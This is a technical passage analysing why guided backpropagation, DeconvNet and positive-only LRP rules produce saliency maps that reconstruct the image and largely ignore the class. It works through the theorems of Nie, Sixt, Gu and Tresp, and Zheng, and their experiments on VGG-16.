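A patch of two pixels, (2, 1), shows how the sum of the active filters comes to resemble the input. Suppose there are four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all with the same positive output weight. The first two are active and add up to (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the patch. Adding the four diagonal filters of length one activates two more, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the total becomes (2.41, 1), with a cosine of 0.998. The sum resembles the patch, although no filter was made to detect it, because the filters' directions are spread evenly and the forward mask keeps only the half that have a positive dot product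 with the patch.

The assumption that all patches have the same length is false for photographs, where a dark patch is much shorter than a bright one. Without this assumption, the "recovered" image in a shallow random network is closer to a map of local contrast than to a copy of the input. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and each patch is two neighbouring pixels. Scaling each patch to length one and adding the overlaps gives 1.41, 0.90, 1.69 and 1.41 for the four inner pixels. The bright half is five times as bright as the dark half, yet the score is 1.41 inside both halves, and only the pixels next to the jump stand out.

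### Why the gradient gives noise

The same two averages explain how the other methods behave. The plain gradient keeps the sign of the output weights, and DeconvNet has no forward mask.

| Method | Average weight on a filter | Average of the filters it adds up | Expected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$ | zero, leaving noise |
| DeconvNet | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | 0 | zero, leaving noise |
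| Guided backpropagation | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$ | the normalised patches |

Nie and colleagues state in their second theorem that the gradient and DeconvNet maps of this network approach pure Gaussian noise. By the same symmetry as before, exactly one of any filter and its opposite is active, so the mask halves the average square of each filter entry, from $c^2$ to $c^2/2$. With $N$ filters and output weights of variance $c^2$, each entry of the gradient's $g_j$ therefore has variance $Nc^4/2$. The DeconvNet entries have the same variance because rectification halves the average square of the output weights instead. The published proof has a small extra term that depends on the image, which Nie and colleagues argue is negligible. A direct calculation doesn't produce this term, which comes from using a slightly wrong distribution for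 the inactive filters.

DeconvNet without pooling is no better than the gradient at reconstructing the image. It begins to behave like guided backpropagation once the network has max-pooling, which serves the same role as the forward mask that DeconvNet lacks.

In this network, the gradient maps of two classes are unrelated patterns of noise, while the guided maps are both approximately the image. The gradient is class-sensitive, but its maps explain nothing because a random network's scores don't reflect any training. The theorem is informative about guided backpropagation because the network is untrained, so a clear picture of a cat in a guided map can only have come from the photograph.

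### How many filters it takes

The theorem needs a large number of filters, and Nie and colleagues give a bound for it. To bring the average of the active filters to within a distance $\epsilon$ of its expected value with high probability, it is enough to have

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where the tilde hides some further factors. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels has $m = 27$ weights. Nie and colleagues conclude that on the order of a thousand such filters keep the error below 0.1. The bound depends on the size of a filter and not on the size of the image, which is why they regard small filters as the second main cause of the sharp pictures, next to backward rectification.

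An error of 0.1 is less impressive than it sounds. With $c = 1$ the expected value itself has a length of only 0.4, so the error is a quarter of the signal. The bound also leaves out the output weights, which add noise of their own. If we include them, the typical error of $g_j$ relative to its expected length works out as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2 m - 1}{N}} .$$

By this measure, an error of one tenth requires about 26,500 filters of size 27, which is more than any common network has in its first layer.

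Recognisable maps are possible with far fewer filters because the patches overlap. One network that Nie and colleagues tested had 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels in three channels, which moved two pixels at a time. For a single patch, the formula gives an error more than twice as large as the signal. But about 12 patches share each pixel, and their errors are largely independent, which reduces the error to roughly 0.7 of the signal. The resulting picture was grainy, but the cat in it was recognisable.

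### Edges in the true gradient

Backward rectification is not the only way to get a picture out of random filters. The one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues, whose output is simply the sum of all activations, produces something like an edge map even with the true gradient. For a filter of 3 by 3 weights, the gradient at an inner pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} a_{p+d}\, w_d ,$$

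where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, counted from its centre, and $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Nine units decide the value, and each is either on or off, so a given filter can produce at most $2^9 = 512$ different scores, whatever the image. An even region can get only two of them, the sum of the filter's weights or zero, and all the others mark a change in brightness.

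This is consistent with the second theorem, in which the gradient of a random convolutional network is noise because the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. A network that sums its activations effectively has an output weight of +1 on every unit. If such a network had many random filters instead of one, its true gradient would average to the same normalised patches as the guided map.

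A picture of the input appears when the backward signal has a positive average at the units the image activates. Guided backpropagation guarantees this by zeroing the signal's negative values, whatever the output weights are. A network whose output weights are mostly positive would show some of the same effect with an unmodified gradient. Adebayo and colleagues suggest their principle may carry over to several stacked convolutional layers, but they did not analyse that case.

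### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the signal that reaches the first hidden layer no longer consists of output weights. It has already passed through all the layers above. In the notation used for the backward pass, with $r_l$ for the signal at layer $l$, it is

$$r_1 = W_2^T M_2\,[r_2]^+ .$$

Nie and colleagues argue that the entries of $r_1$ behave like independent normal variables with mean zero, as the output weights did. If so, the calculation for the shallow network applies unchanged, and depth makes almost no difference. Each entry of $r_1$ is a sum over many second-layer units, and each term contains one random weight. A single weight among hundreds hardly affects whether its unit is active, so they treat the weights as independent of the forward mask. The sum is then approximately normal with mean zero.

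This step conflicts with the calculation behind the paper's own theorem. A unit in the second layer is active when its weights have a positive inner product with the activations $h_1$ below it. By the argument for the active filters, the weights of active units therefore lean towards $h_1$. The lean is tiny in each weight, but it has the same direction in all active units, and backward rectification has made all their signals positive, so it accumulates in the sum instead of cancelling. The expected value of $r_1$ is therefore a positive multiple of $h_1$, not zero.

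The conclusion survives the correction. Suppose that $r_1$ were exactly proportional to the activations. Each filter would then get the weight $\max(0, w_i \cdot x_j)$ in place of a rectified random number, and the average term would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,w\cdot x_j)\;w\big] = \frac{c^2}{2}\,x_j .$$

This is the patch itself, not divided by its length, so it preserves even the differences in brightness. A deep random network might therefore reconstruct the image more faithfully than a shallow one. This fits the findings of Nie and colleagues, who saw that guided maps from a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph.

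### From random to trained weights

Training destroys the symmetry that all these averages depend on. The filters no longer point in every direction, and the weights of different layers are no longer independent. Nie and colleagues have no theorem for trained networks, but they offer two arguments, one about the convolutional layers and one about the fully connected layers above them.

Trained filters occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches, so some patches activate no filter. Nie and colleagues say these patches lie in a "dead zone". The forward mask blocks the backward signal at every inactive unit, so these patches contribute nothing to the map. Trained first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so uniform areas tend to disappear there. Each higher convolutional layer removes more patches that lack the patterns it responds to, leaving a partial reconstruction.

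This predicts maps that resemble edges but leave some out, which is what Nie and colleagues found. They built a simple detector of vertical edges by subtracting each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel. The guided maps of a trained VGG-16 looked very similar to the detector's output, but parts of the background were missing.

The dead zones explain what the map leaves out. They do not explain why it leaves out the same things for every class. For that, Nie and colleagues turn to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. Let $F_u(x)$ be the guided map that results from starting the backward pass at unit $u$ of this layer, and let $r_u$ be the signal that arrives there when we explain some class. The map for that class is then approximately

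$$s(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u \max(0, r_u)\, F_u(x),$$

with $Z$ as a normalising constant. If all the $F_u(x)$ are nearly the same picture $F(x)$, it moves in front of the sum. The class then determines only the number $\sum_u \max(0, r_u)$, which makes the whole map brighter or darker, and rescaling removes even that.

The explanation depends on whether the units have nearly the same map. Nie and colleagues' evidence is a pair of histograms of the weights leading into two randomly chosen units, numbers 26 and 44. Both distributions were narrow, roughly normal and very similar.

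Maps with similar histograms can still be very different, because a histogram records which values occur but not where. For example, the weight vectors (1, −1, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, −1, 1) have identical histograms but point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. Two long vectors of independent normal weights also have almost the same histogram, and their cosine is close to zero.

Backward rectification does narrow the gap. After it sets the negative entries to zero, the cosine between two independent normal vectors rises from about 0 to

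$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,v)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,v)^2]} = \frac{c^2/2\pi}{c^2/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32 .$$

That is far from identical. If the units of the first fully connected layer end up with almost the same map, most of the agreement must arise as the signal passes back through the 13 convolutional layers, which the histograms don't cover. The claim that guided maps of trained networks ignore the class therefore rests on experiments, not on a proof.

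### The experiments on VGG-16

Nie and colleagues measured class sensitivity in a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights, using 10,000 images from the ImageNet test set. For each image, they chose two logits at random, computed a map for each, and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more between classes than guided backpropagation's did. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that what makes guided backpropagation's pictures cleaner also makes them even less sensitive to class.

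This sample is far broader than the single tabby cat they used to introduce the problem. The distance shows that guided maps are nearly constant across classes, but it is a poor measure of the gradient's quality, because two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart (about 1.41 if both have length one). The gradient also scored high in the random network, where there was nothing to explain.

They also altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The picture looked the same, but VGG-16 now classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly. The guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, although both the predicted class and the pattern of active units in the middle of the network had changed. This is what we would expect if these maps reconstruct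 the image, since the image had barely changed.

The panda result comes from one image judged by eye, and later work makes it less clear that this result sets guided backpropagation apart. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) altered ImageNet images with three attacks on VGG-16. With every existing saliency method they compared, an image's map looked the same before and after the attack.

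In their most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. With only the first convolutional layer trained, the guided map still contained most of the photograph. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once the trained part reached the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the map was almost the same as that of the fully trained network. Two convolutional layers and all three fully connected layers were still random at that point, so the trained weights of the top five of the 16 weight layers contributed almost nothing to the map.

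They then did the reverse, keeping all the trained weights except those of one layer.

| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First layer of block 1 | Blurry |
| First layer of block 3 | Sharp, with much of the background |
| First layer of block 5 | Sharp, without the background |

Lower random layers damaged the map more. The blurry map in the first row contradicts what Adebayo and colleagues first reported and agrees with their later correction.

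These mixed networks also limit the theory's scope. Nie and colleagues describe the recovery of the image as "unrelated to the network decisions". This is true by default for a random network. In a trained one, the convolutional weights determine which patches survive, and the network's decision depends on the same weights. A guided map that shows a dog's face and omits the grass behind it contains information about what the convolutional layers respond to, but not about how the layers above use those responses to choose between classes.

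### The class information that remains

According to the argument for trained networks, the class affects only the brightness of the map. If so, the maps for two classes must be exact multiples of each other, and rescaling must make them identical. Gu and Tresp tested this in a reply to Nie and colleagues.

They adapted a trained VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC 2012, whose photographs often show objects of several classes, and selected validation images with more than one label. For every pair of classes in an image, they computed a guided map for each class. They first compared which pixels had positive scores. The two maps matched on nearly all pixels for every pair, so the maps for different classes select almost the same pixels. They then compared the maps' average scores without rescaling. The difference ranged from 0 to 0.8 of the larger average.

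Gu and Tresp count the difference in averages as class information that is not visible in the usual display. It is compatible with the theory, though, because Nie and colleagues predict a difference in overall brightness. The next step of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Gu and Tresp divided each map by the sum of its scores, separately for each colour channel, subtracted one class's map from the other's and kept the positive part. Nothing would remain if the maps were exact multiples of each other, but what remained looked meaningful. For an image of a sheepdog, the difference map concentrated on the dog's head. When an attack had misled the network, the difference map for the wrong class concentrated on the background and parts of the body.

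They also tested this quantitatively on images that an attack had altered. They ranked the pixels by their saliency scores, perturbed the highest-ranked ones and measured how often the network returned to the correct class. If a map identifies the pixels behind the mistake, perturbing them should weaken the attack. Perturbing pixels chosen with the difference maps restored accuracy more than using the other methods' maps did. Perturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again because it also destroyed the real object.

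Nie and colleagues' approximation is therefore close but not exact. A guided map is mostly a picture that all classes share, plus a small remainder that depends on the class. The remainder is too faint to see until subtracting another class's map removes the shared picture.

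## The second explanation: positive-only signals converge on one direction

Nie and colleagues' argument for trained networks depends on the units of an upper layer having nearly identical maps, which their histograms do not establish. Sixt and colleagues describe a mechanism that could make the maps this similar. When every layer passes on only positive contributions, signals that start out different converge on nearly the same direction as they move down the network. The upper layers can then change only the brightness of the map. The proof covers several close relatives of guided backpropagation, but not guided backpropagation itself.

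### The z+ rule

The proof concerns the z+ rule, the variant of LRP that passes on positive contributions only. A unit's relevance is its share of the logit. Unit $i$ with activation $h_i$ contributes $w_{ji}h_i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. The rule divides the relevance of unit $j$ among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R^{(l-1)}_i = \sum_j \frac{(w_{ji} h_i)^+}{\sum_k (w_{jk} h_k)^+}\; R^{(l)}_j .$$

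The backward pass starts with the value of the logit being explained. Inactive hidden units receive no relevance because their activation is zero, so the rule implicitly applies a forward mask.

A unit with weights (2, −1) and inputs (3, 2) receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its value is 4. The basic LRP rule gives the inputs scores of 6 and −2, while the z+ rule gives all 4 to the first input and 0 to the second.

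Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory meant to justify such rules, can produce the same split. It uses a "root point", a set of inputs at which the unit's value would be zero, and credits each input with its share of the change in that value between the root point and the actual inputs. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the z+ rule follows if only the inputs with positive weights change. In the example, lowering the first input from 3 to 1 brings the unit to zero, so that input gets all the credit.

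Deep Taylor Decomposition originally used the rule in every layer except the first, and LRP users call it the α1β0 rule.

In the earlier four-hidden-unit example, the z+ rule gives the two pixels scores of (2.4, 0.6) for class A and (2.86, 2.14) for class B. The cosine between these maps is 0.92. Gradient times input keeps the negative contributions and gives maps of (4, −1) and (2, 3), which have a cosine of 0.34.

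### A chain of non-negative matrices

For a given image, the fractions in the z+ rule are fixed numbers. We can collect those of layer $l$ in a matrix $Z_l$, where row $i$ and column $j$ hold the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$ below. The finished map is then

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R^{(n)} .$$

This has the same form as the gradient, except that every entry of $Z_l$ is zero or positive, while the gradient's matrices contain negative entries.

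The theorem of Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that approaches a limit. It excludes limits with a column of zeros and limits in which two columns are at right angles. For all others, the product converges to a rank-1 matrix, one that sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed direction:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T .$$

Here $c$ is the fixed direction, and $\gamma$ determines how long the result is for each starting vector.

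The proof in the appendix also excludes columns with a single non-zero entry, and a small example shows why. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 2]], written row by row, has no zero column, and its columns (1, 0) and (1, 2) are not at right angles. But repeated multiplication by this matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) towards (1, 1), so the angle between the two directions never falls below 45 degrees.

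The idea behind the proof is geometric. Multiplying the first non-negative matrix by a second gives a product whose columns are sums of the first matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the cone those columns span. Each further matrix therefore gives a cone inside the previous one, and the theorem's conditions ensure that the cones shrink to a single line.

Repeated multiplication by [[2, 1], [1, 2]] illustrates the shrinking cone. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2), then (5, 4) and (4, 5), then (14, 13) and (13, 14). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997, and the angle falls from 90 degrees to 37, 13 and 4. Each multiplication triples the part the two vectors share, which points along (1, 1), and leaves their difference unchanged.

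A real network has a finite number of layers, often of different sizes, so the theorem can't tell us how close its chain comes to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues simulated products of non-negative matrices and found that they converge exponentially fast. Width helps too. Suppose each layer has $N$ units and the matrix entries are independent normal numbers with the negative ones set to zero. Two columns of one such matrix have a cosine of about 0.32. After multiplication by a second matrix of this kind, the cosine works out as roughly

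$$\frac{1}{1 + (\pi-1)^2/N},$$

which is 0.995 for a thousand units. In fully connected layers, two steps could therefore be enough to remove most of the difference between two signals.

Convolutions converge more slowly because each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below. Units far apart share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles, a case the theorem excludes in the limit. With 1×1 filters, signals at different positions never mix, so each position converges separately. Larger filters overlap, so stacking them gradually connects distant positions.

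### What the upper layers can still change

Suppose the product of the lower matrices is already close to $c\gamma^T$, and a signal $r$ arrives from above. The map is then

$$c\,\gamma^T r = (\gamma \cdot r)\, c .$$

The expression in brackets is a single number that multiplies every pixel in the map equally. Everything the upper layers computed about the image, including what distinguishes one class from another, affects the map only through this number.

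Under the z+ rule, each column of $Z_l$ sums to one because a unit passes on exactly the relevance it receives, so the columns of any product of these matrices also sum to one. If we scale $c$ so that its entries sum to one, every entry of $\gamma$ must be one too. The factor is then the sum of the incoming relevance, which is the logit itself. If the logit for "dog" is 12 and the logit for "cat" is 6, the dog map is the cat map at twice the brightness. Sixt and Landgraf point out that most users normalise the map before they display it, which removes this remaining difference between the classes.

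The upper layers have more influence when the signals have converged only within each position. Sixt and Landgraf discuss a common combination that uses the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and a rule equivalent to gradient times input in the fully connected ones. The resulting maps change with the class, but the convolutional layers still produce a fixed pattern that the signal from above can only scale region by region. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the whole map has only 64 scaling factors.

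### Negative weights and guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its weight matrices keep their negative entries, and because its backward pass is nonlinear, no fixed chain of matrices applies to every starting vector. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat its failure separately and explain it using Nie and colleagues' analysis.

The table shows how much this matters for three small matrices. It gives the cosine between the images of (1, 0) and (0, 1) after one, two and three multiplications. In the last column, backward rectification precedes each multiplication, as in guided backpropagation with all units active.

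| Matrix | Multiplication only | With backward rectification |
|---|---|---|
| [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 0.8, 0.976, 0.997 | 0.8, 0.976, 0.997 |
| [[1, −1], [1, 1]] | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.71, 1 |
| [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] | −0.8, −0.976, −0.997 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 |

Without rectification, the second matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular however long the chain is. The third matrix also has negative entries, but the two output vectors converge to the same line, pointing in opposite directions. Negative entries therefore can keep directions distinct along a chain but don't guarantee it. A method that passes negative signals could still lose the information from the upper layers.

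Rectification has opposite effects with these two matrices. With the second, it makes the signals merge completely, because it removes the negative signals that would have kept them apart. With the third, it prevents the signals from converging. Each multiplication produces one positive and one negative entry, rectification removes the negative one, and the two signals return to their original directions each time. Guided backpropagation therefore does not always converge, and whether it does in a trained image network has to be measured.

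### PatternNet and power iteration

The theorem does not cover PatternNet and PatternAttribution either, but Sixt and colleagues found another reason to expect convergence. Both methods are based on the observation that a unit's weights partly serve to cancel distracting variation in its input, so the weights need not point in the direction of the signal the unit detects. PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with "patterns" estimated from data, which describe how the input typically changes when the unit's output rises. PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern, entry by entry, by the weights.

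For a linear unit $y = w \cdot h$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly they vary and how they vary together. The denominator is just a number. The direction of the pattern is that of $\Sigma w$, the weights multiplied once by the covariance matrix.

Power iteration finds the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors most by repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by the matrix. Computing a pattern amounts to one step of power iteration with $\Sigma$. All units in a layer have the same inputs and therefore the same $\Sigma$, so their patterns all turn towards the direction in which the inputs vary most.

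For example, suppose two independent inputs have variances 9 and 1. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), have a cosine of 0.976. One layer has aligned them as closely as two multiplications by [[2, 1], [1, 2]] did in the earlier example, even though one of the weights is negative. Each such matrix is already close to rank 1, and multiplying many of them brings the product even closer to rank 1.

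The formula is exact only for linear units. In a ReLU network, the patterns come from the cases where a unit is active. Sixt and colleagues measured the degree of alignment.

### Measuring the convergence

Cosine similarity convergence (CSC) measures how far two random signals started at an upper layer have aligned when they reach a lower one. The procedure works for any backward rule:

1. Run the trained network on an image and keep all its activations.
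2. Choose an upper layer and replace the backward signal there with a random vector, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean zero.
3. Send this vector down through the network with the method's own rule.
4. Do the same with another random vector, for the same image and the same layer.
5. Compute the cosine between the two signals at each lower layer.

The two starting vectors are almost perpendicular. With a thousand entries, for instance, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. If the layers in between act like a rank-1 matrix, both signals end up on the same line. They may point in opposite directions along it, since a random start can have either sign, so a cosine of −1 indicates collapse as clearly as +1.

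Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors for each of 200 images, which gives ten pairs per image and 2,000 pairs in all. Like the random-logit test, CSC leaves the trained network intact. It also shows at which layer the signals converge.

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method tested except DeepLIFT and LRP-z, the basic LRP rule that amounts to gradient times input. On VGG-16, convergence was weaker for an LRP rule that multiplies positive contributions by five and subtracts four times the negative ones. These exceptions fit the idea that negative contributions help keep signals from converging. The theorem predicts the result for the z+ rule, but the evidence for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the pattern methods is only empirical.

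For guided backpropagation, a value this high means that random signals from an upper layer reach the bottom as nearly the same pattern. It doesn't prove that all signals do, because the rule is nonlinear and special starting vectors may behave differently, as the third matrix in the table shows. The rows of output weights for real classes aren't random either, but the random-logit test, which used those rows, showed the same insensitivity, so the two experiments support each other.

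A rough calculation shows how much of this alignment rectification could produce by itself. Take a wide network with independent random weights, and ignore the slight dependence between the weights and the forward masks. Multiplication by the weights then preserves the angle between two signals, and so does the mask. Rectification reduces it. If the angle is $\theta$ in radians, the cosine after one rectification is

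$$\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi} .$$

Two signals that start perpendicular have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after the first layer, then 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next four. The plain gradient, which doesn't set negative signal values to zero, would leave them perpendicular.

VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs, and the formula gives 0.92 after 15 rectifications. Reaching 0.99 would take more than 50. Sixt and colleagues measured at least 0.99, so rectification of independent signals can't be the whole explanation. The dependence that the calculation ignores is a likely reason for the rest. Active units' weights tend to align with the activations below them, which pulls every rectified signal in the same direction. Training may also add structure that neither calculation covers.

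Two maps of length one with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by a vector of length 0.14. That difference could include the faint class-dependent pattern that Gu and Tresp found.

### An objection from question answering

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, reported experiments that seemed to contradict the claim that the z+ rule ignores the upper layers. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them, such as the colour of a certain object. The exact pixels of every object are known, so one can check how much of a saliency map falls on the object the question is about. Of the LRP variants they tried, the best used the z+ rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for the input layer.

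In a later version of the work, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, Arras and colleagues suggest that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. They used a relation network, which compares all pairs of positions in an image. It has four convolutional layers, four fully connected layers for the comparisons, three more for choosing the answer, and a separate module that processes the question.

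Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same design to 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3%, and computed 1,000 maps with the z+ rule. For each image, they changed either the answer to be explained or the question. The map for a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", looked the same as the map for the right one. Changing the question highlighted other regions. Most pixels differed little in either comparison, but near-maximum differences were about ten times as common when the question changed.

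The question changes the map because it enters the network during the forward pass, before the layers that compare positions. It therefore changes the activations, and the z+ rule multiplies by activations at every layer. The answer enters only at the top of the backward pass. A map can thus mark the right object without depending on the network's answer, and a test that checks only the object's location won't detect this. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the map would stay the same if someone retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" wherever the network used to answer "cube".

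This is good evidence against the idea that only very deep networks are affected. It comes from one architecture, but it agrees with an earlier observation. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied the z+ rule in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which has only eight weight layers, and found that the maps varied with the image but highlighted the same foreground objects whichever class was under study.

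### Later theory

Sixt and Landgraf also asked whether Deep Taylor Decomposition justifies preferring a rule with this defect, and found that the theory hardly restricts the choice of root points. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they can vary with the input, a suitable choice can justify any map. The non-negative matrices that cause the convergence therefore come from one choice of root points, which the theory permits but does not require.

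The theory requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. In a test on a small random network with three layers of ten units, every rule tried, including z+, produced some root points outside that region. This weakens the theory's claim to justify the z+ rule, but it doesn't affect the convergence theorem, which depends only on the matrices.

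Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) also treat LRP as a product of matrices in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, but they do so to study how quickly the average of many maps converges, for example when a user averages over noisy copies of an image. They derived limits on how large the scores can become. For the LRP family that includes the z+ rule, these limits, unlike those for the gradient, do not depend on the size of the network's weights.

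The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* bounds how much one layer can stretch a signal. For the z+ rule, the factor is at most the square root of the number of units in the layer's output. The bound neither confirms nor contradicts the rank-1 theorem, because convergence depends on whether a layer stretches one direction much more than the others. For example, the matrices [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] both have non-negative entries and columns that add up to one, and neither stretches any vector. The first leaves every vector unchanged, while the second maps all vectors to multiples of (1, 1) in one step.

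## The case for maps built from positive signals

A map that hardly depends on the upper layers cannot explain why a network chose one class over another. Defenders of guided backpropagation instead use it to see which patterns in an image activate the network's units, and they deliberately drop negative signals for that purpose.

### Showing what activates a unit

Springenberg and colleagues wanted pictures of what single units respond to. DeconvNet could draw these without using any image for units in lower layers, because each responds to one fairly fixed pattern. A unit in an upper layer responds to many patterns that look different, so no single picture represents it. A useful picture of such a unit has to depend on a particular image, and the forward mask ensures that it does.

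In the layer directly below the chosen unit, backward rectification leaves out exactly the neurons that lower the unit's activation, which suits someone who wants to see what excites the unit. The argument is weaker for layers further down, because the method also leaves out neurons that raise the activation indirectly by suppressing a neuron that lowers it.

Springenberg and colleagues computed guided maps for units in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers of their ImageNet network, using the ten image patches that activated each unit most. The maps were sharp, but the forward pass had already selected the patches. Ten patches that strongly activate a dog-face unit will mostly show dog faces, even if the backward pass adds no information about the unit. The maps show that the method can draw such patterns clearly, but not how much a map depends on the unit where the signal starts.

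### Negative filtering rules

Zheng and colleagues offer a more general defence. They hold that a guided map shows the input information a network uses for its decision and does not score each pixel. On this view, a negative value is part of the picture, like a dark area in a photograph, rather than evidence against the class.

Their theory concerns the alignment of a map with the image, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two. A filtering rule is a backward rule that sets some entries of the gradient's matrices to zero:

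$$r_{l-1} = F_l(W_l^T M_l)\, r_l .$$

It is a negative filtering rule if, whenever the filter $F_l$ changes the matrix, the new signal has a larger inner product with the activations below:

$$h_{l-1}\cdot F_l(W_l^T M_l)\, r_l \;>\; h_{l-1}\cdot W_l^T M_l\, r_l .$$

The right-hand side equals $h_l \cdot r_l$, the sum over all units of activation times signal. Activations are never negative, so a term is negative only when its signal is negative. Guided backpropagation removes exactly these terms, which increases the sum.

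In the earlier example with four hidden units, the image was (2, 1). For class A, the gradient map was (2, −1), with an alignment of 0.6 with the image, and the guided map was (2, 1), identical to the image. For class B, the alignment rose from 0.71 with the gradient map to 0.87 with the guided map.

| Method | What the filter keeps | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Units with a positive signal | None |
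| RectGrad | Units whose activation times signal exceeds a threshold | Multiply by the image, keep positive scores |
| LRP with the z+ rule | Positive weights | Multiply by the image |

The last two do not fit the definition perfectly. Kim and colleagues designed RectGrad to keep the units that dominate the output, and argue that a threshold on the signal alone fails to find these units even in a single-layer network. But a threshold above zero also removes small positive terms. If three units contribute 5, 3 and 1 and the threshold is 4, the sum falls from 9 to 5, which violates the definition.

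The z+ rule satisfies the strict inequality only without its normalisation. With the normalisation, each unit passes on as much relevance as it receives, so the two sides are equal. Zheng and colleagues ignore the normalisation because programs rescale maps for display. Ignoring it would be harmless if it were a single factor for the whole map, but it differs from unit to unit. The definition doesn't cover DeconvNet, because DeconvNet has no forward mask.

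A larger inner product with the image also doesn't guarantee better alignment, because the map may grow longer in a different direction. For example, if the image is (1, 0) and two active units have input weights (1, 2) and (0.1, 2) and output weights 1 and −1, the gradient is (0.9, 0), which is perfectly aligned with the image. The guided map is (1, 2), which has a larger inner product but an alignment of only 0.45. The theory therefore needs further assumptions about the weights.

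### The two theorems

The first theorem is about a random network with one hidden layer. It assumes the weights have mean zero and are isotropic, so a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. With enough filters, a negative filtering rule then returns approximately a scaled copy of the image. Nie and colleagues had already proved this for guided backpropagation with normally distributed weights.

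As worded, the theorem also requires the individual weights to be independent. By a classical result of Maxwell, weights that are both independent and isotropic must be normal. The theorem therefore covers non-normal weights only if it requires independence between whole filters rather than between individual weights.

For the z+ rule, the result is less direct. If we average the positive weights of the active filters, assuming normal weights, the value at pixel $i$ of a patch $x$ is proportional to

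$$1 + \frac{x_i}{\lVert x\rVert} .$$

This is a uniform grey with a faint copy of the patch on top. Rescaling for display makes the copy clearer, and multiplying by the image at the end introduces the image a second time.

In a deeper network, the signal that arrives at a layer is no longer independent of the activations there. Nie and colleagues' argument for deep networks leaves out this dependence, which Zheng and colleagues try to account for in their second theorem. The theorem assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Under this assumption, if the signal arriving at the hidden layer is proportional to the activations, the resulting map is at least as well aligned with the image as it would be if the signal had independent, identically distributed entries. The two are equally well aligned only if all activations are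 equal.

A short calculation for guided backpropagation shows why. Let $r$ be the signal after masking and rectification, and $\lVert w\rVert$ the common length of the weight vectors. The map is the sum of the weight vectors multiplied by the entries of $r$. Its inner product with the image is $r\cdot h$, and its length is $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert$, so

$$\cos(\text{map}, x) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}\,\cos(r, h) .$$

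The fraction doesn't depend on the signal. The map matches the image better when the signal matches the activations better, including in cases between the two that the theorem compares.

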